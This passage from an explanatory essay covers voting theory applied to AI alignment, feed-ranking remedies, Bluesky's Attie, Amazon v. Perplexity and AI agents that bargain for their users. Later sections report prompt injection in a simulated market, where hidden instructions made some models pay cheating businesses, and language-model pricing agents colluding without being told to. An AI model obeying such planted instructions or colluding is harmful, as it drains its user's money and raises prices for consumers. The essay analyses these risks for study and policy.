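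Of the four answers, Sen's seems the most useful for designing a feed, because it gives designers a reason to ask why people want what they want. A designer could ask readers whether a post was useful to them, or whether other people should see it. Answers to the second question could include A's disapproval of B's pleasures, but also a warning that a post gives the wrong date for an election. A good ranker should give weight to that warning. A designer who followed Sen would therefore have to ask for reasons, or at least treat "this is false" differently from "I don't like people who read this", and someone would have to judge which reasons count.

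### From voting rules to AI alignment

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem and an older result by the economist Kenneth Arrow to language models. Companies often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the company trains the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. If the people disagree, the company has to combine their preferences into one.

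Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking. It proves that no such rule can always meet four conditions:

- If everyone prefers one answer to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two answers depends only on how people rank those two.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so if it puts answer 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, it puts 1 above 3.
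- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

One of Mishra's examples shows the difficulty. Thirty percent of people rank three answers 1, 2, 3, while 45 percent rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25 percent rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 2 has the most first choices. If answer 3, which has the fewest, drops out, its supporters move to answer 1, which then wins by 55 to 45. (Mishra's text swaps the two winners.) Comparing the answers in pairs doesn't produce an overall winner either, because 55 percent prefer 1 to 2, 75 percent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 percent prefer 3 to 1.

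Two companies could therefore hire people with identical opinions and still build models that behave differently. Mishra wants companies to publish the voting rule they use, so that outsiders can at least see this choice. Publishing the rule would also be useful for feeds that learn from many people's likes.

Mishra concludes from Sen's theorem that no model built democratically can respect every user's private preferences, and that developers should build models for particular groups or tasks instead of one for everyone. This is much the same idea as letting readers choose among ranking algorithms. A group of users that doesn't want to encounter a certain stereotype can have a model that avoids it without persuading everyone else.

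The theorems don't fully support Mishra's claim that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some way. Sen proved that no rule works for every possible set of preferences, but the preferences of an actual group of users may not conflict. If A and B care only about their own screens, for example, there is no cycle.

Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem doesn't produce a cycle either. Reviewers A and B rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that it is too complicated to call (3). A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra concludes that respecting their preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. But both reviewers prefer 3 to 1, and they disagree about 1 and 2, so there is no statement they both prefer to 2, and 2 wins. This mistake in the example doesn't affect the theorem.

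Arrow's theorem is also limited to rules that use only people's rankings and ignore how strongly they feel. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), which cites Mishra, points out that researchers have since studied ways to combine approvals, grades and probabilities, and compared the strengths and weaknesses of these methods. Someone still has to choose among them, but an imperfect method may be good enough.

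Giving each group its own model also doesn't prevent spillovers. If one group's model writes insults that its users send to another group, the second group is harmed no matter what its own model does. Members of a single group will also have some disagreements, though probably fewer.

### Taxes, agreements, defaults and rules

The four remedies below would all improve the result in the invented town, but they differ in who bears the burden and who must decide.

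The textbook remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm. Each user of the engagement-ranked feed causes the others a total harm of 3, so the town could charge 3 for it. Nobody would pay that for a benefit of 1, so everyone would get 0. A tax works better than a ban if some people value the feed much more than others. Suppose 100 residents would each get a benefit of 5 from it. They would pay the tax and use the feed. Their total benefit before tax would be 500 and the harm they caused would be 300, so the town would be 200 better off than with a ban. It could use the tax revenue to compensate the other residents.

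Outside the game, nobody knows what the tax should be. Bursztyn and colleagues think some tax on social media could be justified among the students they studied, but warn that it would be hard to design. Each user makes an app more valuable to other users while harming non-users, so a tax that drives some users away could hurt those who stay. The platform might also hide the tax or pay its users back. To tax feeds, the government would have to decide which rankers are harmful, and a higher tax on feeds it disliked would seriously threaten free speech.

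People can solve the problem without the government by making an agreement, but many of them may have to join. Suppose all 1,001 residents have the feed and some agree to give it up. Each of them loses 1 and gains 0.003 for every other member who quits, so members come out ahead only if at least 335 people join. Even then, each member would do slightly better by secretly keeping the feed, and people who never joined would benefit without giving anything up.

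Small agreements work better if most of the harm comes from people you know. If hostility spreads mainly within a circle of five friends, those five can get most of the benefit by quitting together. Students who share a dormitory or a class might be able to do this. Some members of Bursztyn's team have founded a company, Nomo, that works with businesses such as retailers to organize time away from social media for groups. They acknowledge that many people may not use it. They also have a financial interest in this remedy, so an independent test would be useful.

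A better default requires much less of people. Suppose the town's app starts everyone on a calmer feed, and 10 percent switch to the engagement-ranked one. Those who switch get 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the others get −0.3. Both results are far better than −2 for everyone, and people can still choose their feed. This works as long as most people keep the default.

The drawback of a calmer default is that people who switch away from it gain at the expense of those who don't, and might attract others if their feed is visibly more fun. A company that earns money from attention also has little reason to choose that default on its own. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that regulators could, for example, change the default number and type of notifications and let users turn the rest back on.

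Baseline rules are the strongest remedy because they don't depend on anyone's cooperation. They make the most sense when the harm is severe and few people have a good reason to want what causes it, as with posting someone's address. A rule against all engagement ranking would be much harder to defend. It would help the invented town if everyone there valued the feed at 1, but it would also take the feed from people who get a lot out of it and harm hardly anyone. Bursztyn and colleagues are doubtful about broad restrictions on adults for a similar reason, since many of the students in their study were glad the apps existed.

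They prefer rules aimed at features that make life worse for people who don't use a platform. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, for example, and X hides full threads. A company can attract users this way without making its app any better. A comparable rule for feeds might stop a platform from hiding friends' replies from readers who use an outside ranker.

A and B's disagreement about the lewd post calls for a different response. Taxing B for looking at it, or starting him on a feed that hides it, would burden him because A disapproves. The two can make a deal if they want to. Otherwise, A's preference about B's reading seems a poor reason to restrict it, unless she can show that the post harms somebody. In a real town, many residents would claim that it does, and whoever sets the tax, the default or the rule would have to decide whether to believe them.

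## Personal AI agents and the conflicts between them

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one user, for instance by choosing posts, buying things or negotiating. Picking an agent is a lot like picking a ranking algorithm, since both mean handing decisions to software that someone else built. But a ranking algorithm only changes what its user sees, while an agent can also spend the user's money, send messages and make agreements with other people's agents, whose users may want the opposite.

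### Attie

Bluesky announced Attie on March 28, 2026. Attie builds feeds from requests that users type in ordinary language. One example on Attie's website, reported by Observer, is a request for electronic music and experimental sound from people in the user's network. Attie runs on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to The Indian Express (2026). Users sign in with their Bluesky accounts, and Attie may already have information about their interests because their activity on Bluesky and other AT Protocol apps is mostly public.

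A developer on snarfed.org explains that Attie writes ordinary computer code, which then runs a custom feed like any other. Unlike the research tool Bonsai, it apparently doesn't judge posts one by one. Another participant noticed that Attie also summarizes feeds, so it probably has to send some posts to Claude. Someone who asks for technology news with "no crypto bros" therefore depends on how the model turns that phrase into a rule. She could check the rule if she could see and understand the code. LeafPlaza, which is building a rival European hosting service, complains that users describe what they want but don't own the logic that results.

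Many Bluesky users disliked Attie immediately. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* reports that by March 31, 142,695 accounts had blocked it and 2,259 had followed it, or about 63 blocks per follower. The block count overstates how many people chose to block Attie, because popular blocklists of AI accounts included it, and subscribing to such a list automatically blocks every account on it.

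Jay Graber, Bluesky's former chief executive, led the Attie project. When one user wrote that people didn't want Attie, Graber replied "then don't use it — it's a separate app". That is a good answer for people who don't want to read the feeds Attie builds, but it doesn't help authors who want to keep their posts out of them. Blocking Attie's account doesn't keep the posts out either, because the feeds draw on public data. One participant in the snarfed.org discussion was considering no longer copying their posts to Bluesky's network, because developers there seemed to assume that everyone had agreed to any use of their data.

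Some developers felt threatened too. Trezy's *The Marshmallow Test* describes a presentation at the launch conference that praised community projects such as Graze's feed builder and then, in Trezy's view, signalled that Bluesky was willing to compete with them. Graze has survived so far, and Flipboard bought it in August 2026.

In October 2026, Bluesky extended Attie to make small games, polls and websites. Chen (2026) reports in *Bluesky Attie AI Now Generates Games Polls and Websites* that users can also connect their own AI model or choose an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. At the end of that month, dame.is, a developer who tried the first prototype, still called Attie experimental in *On Attie, atproto, and AI* and wrote that neither the worst fears nor the best hopes about it had come true. Bluesky doesn't appear to have published how many people use Attie.

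### Old problems in a new place

Several problems with rankers apply almost unchanged to agents. Most people keep the default feed, and most will probably keep whichever agent comes with their phone or browser. Attie's users can replace Claude with another model, but few are likely to.

The provider's incentives matter at least as much. Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy a kettle. Kettle A is worth $10 more to her than its price, and kettle B is worth $8 more, but B's maker pays the agent's provider $3 for each sale. A provider that counted its own income equally with her benefit would have the agent buy B, because B's total is $11 and A's is $10. She would be $2 worse off than with A and might never learn that A existed. With a feed, she would see many of the posts and could notice that something was wrong.

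*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) addresses this risk, arguing that agents run by platform companies are likely to increase surveillance, control more of what people pay attention to, and take a cut of the transactions they arrange. The paper favours "agent advocates", which would have no competing obligations to a platform and could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. That would remove one reason for an agent to favour kettle B. But someone would still have to pay for building the agent, and commissions from sellers are an obvious source of money. Bluesky hadn't decided how to charge for Attie when it launched, but Observer reports that the company was considering subscriptions and a marketplace and wanted to avoid advertising.

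### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent also needs access to the services it is supposed to use, and the companies that run them may object. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to stop the agent from doing this. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says Perplexity agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 but later turned it back on and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

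Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, citing security risks. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon was really worried about advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. Both explanations could be true. An agent with access to a customer's account can do real damage if someone tricks it, and an agent that ignores advertisements costs Amazon money.

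In March 2026, a federal judge barred Perplexity from using the agent on Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the order on August 4. Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the computer-access law that Facebook had used against Power Ventures, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any browser. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user is the one accessing Amazon and that the Assistant is a tool.

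This reasoning should also help the makers of re-rankers that run in the user's own browser. In *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented Zuckerman in his case against Meta, says it filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented. Some agents log in to Amazon from their provider's servers, which looks more like what Power Ventures did, and their providers might lose.

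The decision doesn't give users a right to use an agent. Amazon can still prohibit agents in its terms of service, and could presumably close the account of a customer who uses one, as Facebook did with Barclay. If the user is the one who accesses the site, she might also be responsible when her agent does something harmful there, although the court didn't have to decide that.

To decide on a preliminary injunction, the court also had to consider the public interest and the harm to each side. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place after Amazon asked for another hearing. The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

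### What users can change

An agent that is allowed to enter a site still needs limits on what it does there. AI companies publish rules for their assistants, and these are structured roughly like moderation on Bluesky, with personal settings on top of baseline rules.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them. System rules, which OpenAI can vary, rank second. Instructions from developers who build products with the model rank third, followed by the user's own instructions. Guidelines rank last and are defaults that the model can drop if the context suggests the user would prefer something else.

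A user can ask an assistant to criticize bluntly, swear or argue one side of a question, but no setting lets her get help with building a biological weapon. Some limits protect particular people outside the conversation. For example, the assistant shouldn't help someone find a private individual's home address, and Bluesky doesn't leave that decision to readers either.

An assistant can have more than one principal, with the developer ranked above the user. A furniture shop that builds a chatbot with OpenAI's model can tell it to discuss only the shop's own products. A customer who asks where to find a cheaper table won't get much help, which is reasonable as long as she knows the chatbot is the shop's. The same restriction would be a much bigger problem in an assistant sold to her as a personal agent.

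Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar structure in *Personalisation within Bounds*, except that governments set the top layer of restrictions, which nobody can change. Companies add their own requirements, and users adjust the model within those limits. A user who dislikes a company's requirements can switch to another company, but she can't escape the government's. In the *Model Spec*, a company writes the unchangeable rules, so users can escape them by leaving, whether they disagree with the rules or want to do harm.

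Kirk and colleagues also worry about risks that are hard to see in any single answer. An assistant that always agrees with its user's politics might never break a rule, but millions of such assistants could make a society more polarized. Another of their concerns is that only some people can afford a good personal model. That inequality matters more when the models deal with each other.

Most rules for assistants deal with how to treat the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also briefly covers the other party in a negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate toward that person but not represent their interests. If two people use Claude to bargain with each other, each has a loyal agent, and neither agent is responsible for making the result fair.

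### Two loyal agents and $100

Suppose a baker and a florist could together save $100 a week by sharing a delivery van. Each has an agent that negotiates the best terms it can for her. Having an agent on each side doesn't settle how to divide the savings, since every extra dollar for the baker is a dollar less for the florist.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Take each person's gain compared with having no deal, multiply the two gains, and choose the division with the largest product:

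(baker's share − what she gets without a deal) × (florist's share − what she gets without a deal)

If neither can save anything alone, an equal split gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a 60/40 split gives 60 × 40 = 2,400. The equal split gives the highest product of any division.

Now suppose the baker has found a courier who would save her $40 a week without the florist. An equal split gives a product of 10 × 50 = 500, while a 70/30 split gives the maximum, 30 × 30 = 900. In effect, each side first receives what it could get without a deal, and they divide the remaining $60 equally, so the baker gets $40 + $30 = $70.

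| Baker without a deal | Florist without a deal | Baker's share | Florist's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| $40 | $0 | $70 | $30 |
| $40 | $20 | $60 | $40 |
| $80 | $0 | $90 | $10 |

The van saves the same $100 in every row, but the florist's share depends on how easily each party could walk away from the deal, which in real life often depends on money, property and the law. A platform that ranks a feed has to give each stakeholder a weight. Here the outside options and the bargaining rule determine how much each person's interests count, without anyone setting a weight.

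Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. There must be no other division that both people would prefer, and people in identical positions must get identical gains. The result must not depend on the units used to measure each person's benefit, and removing an option that the rule wouldn't have picked must not change it.

The last condition is the most disputed. Suppose the baker spends only $60 a week on deliveries, so she can't save more than that, and neither of them has an outside option. Nash's rule still gives 50/50, because the $60 limit excludes only divisions that the rule wouldn't have produced anyway. Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could possibly get. That ratio is now 60 to 100, so the baker gets $37.50 and the florist $62.50. Whoever programs the agents could reasonably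 pick either rule.

Nash's rule can also be hard on people who need the deal most. Suppose the baker is so short of money that the first few dollars matter far more to her than later ones, and we measure her benefit by the square root of her share, x. The florist's benefit rises evenly with each dollar. The product is then

√x × (100 − x)

which is largest when x is about 33. The baker gets $33 instead of $50 because losing the deal would hurt her more. Someone who weighed their interests on purpose might well have given her more than half.

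So far, both agents have known the truth about the outside options. If the baker has no courier but her agent convinces the florist's agent that she does, she gets $70 instead of $50, and the florist loses $20. If each agent claims that its user could save $60 alone, the claims add up to $120, no division of $100 satisfies both, and the deal falls through. Each user then loses the $50 she would have got if the agents had been honest.

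Leaving agents' honesty to users or providers is awkward, because a baker whose agent never bluffs is at a disadvantage against a florist whose agent does. Customers therefore have a reason to prefer providers that allow bluffing. A rule against bluffing works much better if it covers both agents.

### Agents in a real market

In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents trade real belongings for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100 (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted offers and haggled with one another without consulting the employees again. The employees exchanged goods based on the results of one market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each.

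Anthropic ran the market four times. In the run that counted, everyone had Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5. In some of the other runs, people had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model. The Opus agents made about two more deals per person than the Haiku agents. They also sold items for around $2.70 more and bought them for around $2.50 less, a difference of more than 10 percent on an average deal.

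People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice, and they rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger agent did. This seems the most important finding, because competition between agents can only protect people who know when to switch. A buyer whose agent overpays by $2.50 for a used lamp is unlikely to notice, because the price still looks plausible.

Some people told their agents to negotiate aggressively, but negotiating instructions had no clear effect on prices. The experiment had 69 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The participants were also colleagues at an AI company trading small items, and they may have been friendlier and more trusting than strangers bargaining over rent.

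In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and home repairs, contacted businesses' agents, compared their offers and paid. A typical run had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers measured welfare as the value of what customers got minus the price.

The best models came close to the highest possible welfare when the search tool gave them suitable businesses to choose from. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and more search results often didn't help, because most models contacted only a few businesses anyway. All the models tended strongly to accept the first offer they received. The researchers estimated that this made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a better offer.

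If real agents behave like this, businesses will spend money on speed that they could have spent on quality. A slow but excellent plumber would lose customers even though none of them had decided that speed mattered. Authors face a similar problem in a chronological feed, where posting at the right moment attracts more readers.

The researchers also let some businesses cheat, for example with invented awards or hidden instructions meant to take over the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these attacks. Some other models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to the cheating businesses when the hidden instructions were strong enough. The *Model Spec* is meant to prevent this by having models treat instructions in web pages or other tool output as information, with no authority by default. All the models in the study are now old, so the exact results probably don't hold for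 current agents, but cheating methods have also had time to improve.

### Stronger and weaker negotiators

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds to *Project Deal*'s evidence that a better model gets its user a better price. In the study, language models bargained over 100 real products, including electronics and cars. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Different models got significantly different results for the people they represented, both as buyers and as sellers.

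Some agents also made mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. Buyers' agents sometimes agreed to pay more than their budget, and sellers' agents sometimes sold for less than the wholesale price. An agent like this is loyal in the sense that it serves nobody else's interests, but its user would have been better off without it.

An agent's instructions can affect how well it negotiates, as can the model it runs on. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held an international competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, then ran about 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of what was being divided. This differs from what Anthropic found, perhaps because competitors work much harder on their prompts than office workers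 selling items such as a lamp, and because far smaller effects can be detected across 180,000 negotiations.

It is mildly encouraging that warm agents do better. An agent that finds out what the other side cares about can discover trades that benefit both, such as an earlier delivery date in exchange for a lower price. But once those trades are used up, the two sides still have to divide what is left, and the better negotiator will get more of it. In the van example, Nash's rule would give the user $50. If her agent is good enough to get her $60, the extra $10 comes from the other person. If both people then pay for better agents, they may end up back at $50 each, minus what they paid.

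### The case for letting agents bargain

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about this bargaining. In his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), he argues that AI agents could settle many conflicts that we now leave to regulators, or leave unresolved because negotiating would take too long.

The argument comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a bar earns $60 a night from live music, which costs the neighbour $100 in lost sleep. If the law lets the bar play, the neighbour could pay it to stop. Any price between $60 and $100 would leave both better off, and Nash's rule gives $80. If the law instead gives the neighbour a right to quiet, the bar would have to pay at least $100 to play, which is more than the music earns. Either way, the bar doesn't play, because quiet is worth more to the neighbour than the music is to the bar.

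This works only if bargaining is cheap. The deal in which the neighbour pays creates a total gain of $40. If the meetings, the contract and the checking cost $50, the deal won't happen and the music goes on. Agents that could do all this for a dollar would make the deal worthwhile, along with many others that people don't bother with today.

Agents could also take account of details that a general rule misses. A city might ban live music after 11 p.m. everywhere. But the neighbour may work nights on Fridays and not mind the noise then, and the bar may care most about Fridays. Their agents could use these details to reach a deal that is better for both than the city's rule, without any official needing to know her shifts.

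For feeds, such agents might make the kind of deal in Gibbard's answer to Sen's paradox, in which people trade away their rights over what they read. They might even help the hypothetical town where each of 1,001 residents uses an engagement-ranked feed and ends up with −2. Their agents could do what people could hardly organize by hand and write a contract under which everyone gives up the feed, but only if all 1,001 sign. Each resident would go from −2 to 0, and nobody could gain by refusing, because one refusal would cancel the deal.

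However, a contract like this gives every agent a veto. The residents would gain 2,002 in total, so a loyal agent might refuse to sign unless its user got a large part of that. If several agents did this, the deal could collapse. If the contract required only 900 signatures, no single agent could block it, but every loyal agent would try to keep its user among the 101 who didn't have to sign. Someone would also have to check which feed each resident uses, and many people would dislike that monitoring more than the feed itself.

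Under Krier's proposal, the state would still define rights, enforce contracts and prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI. He describes alignment as a set of nested dolls, with the law outermost, then the rules of competing providers, then the wishes of the individual. This is close to the framework that Kirk and colleagues proposed. In the case of the bar, the law decides whether the neighbour pays $80 a night for her sleep or nothing. Coase's argument shows that the street will be quiet under either law, but it doesn't help to choose between them.

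### Collusion and people without an agent

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect more problems when agents interact. They divide the failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents have the same goals but fail to act together. In conflict, they have different goals and fail to cooperate, as when two agents negotiating over a van both bluff and lose the deal. In collusion, they cooperate when other people need them to compete.

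Collusion is the most difficult case for the idea that everyone should have a loyal agent, because agents can collude while serving their own users very well. Suppose a town has two plumbers, a repair costs either of them $60, and customers would pay up to $100. Competition should push the price close to $60. If the plumbers' agents find a way to keep it at $100, they have served both plumbers well, but each customer pays about $40 more than they would under competition.

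AI agents may collude without instructions to do so. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pricing agents built on language models into simulated markets. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions noticeably affected how high the prices went. Competition authorities usually look for an agreement between companies, but they may find no messages between agents that have each learned not to start a price war.

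Hammond and colleagues list several risk factors, including information that one agent has and another lacks, and the difficulty of making believable promises. Better agents might reduce both problems. For example, an agent could let a trusted program check its user's outside option without revealing it to the other side. That would remove the baker's incentive to lie about her courier. But both sides would have to use the same program and trust whoever runs it, which is already a kind of common rule.

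Common rules could also limit the damage from unequal agents. A law might require providers to tell users how their agent performs against others, which would help people like those in Anthropic's market who didn't know they were losing. It might also standardize some contracts, leaving less for a more capable agent to win. Or a city could offer every resident a decent agent for free, much as courts provide lawyers to people who can't afford one. All of these have drawbacks. A standard contract, for example, would rule out some of the unusual deals that Krier values most.

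Better agents don't help people who aren't part of the negotiation. If the agents for a bar and its neighbour agree on loud music every Friday, a family across the street may lose sleep too. The family might have its own agent, and that agent might learn of the deal in time. Children, people who refuse to use AI and people who haven't been born yet are harder to include. A government could appoint an agent to bargain for them, but it would first have to decide what that agent should ask for and how much it may give up.
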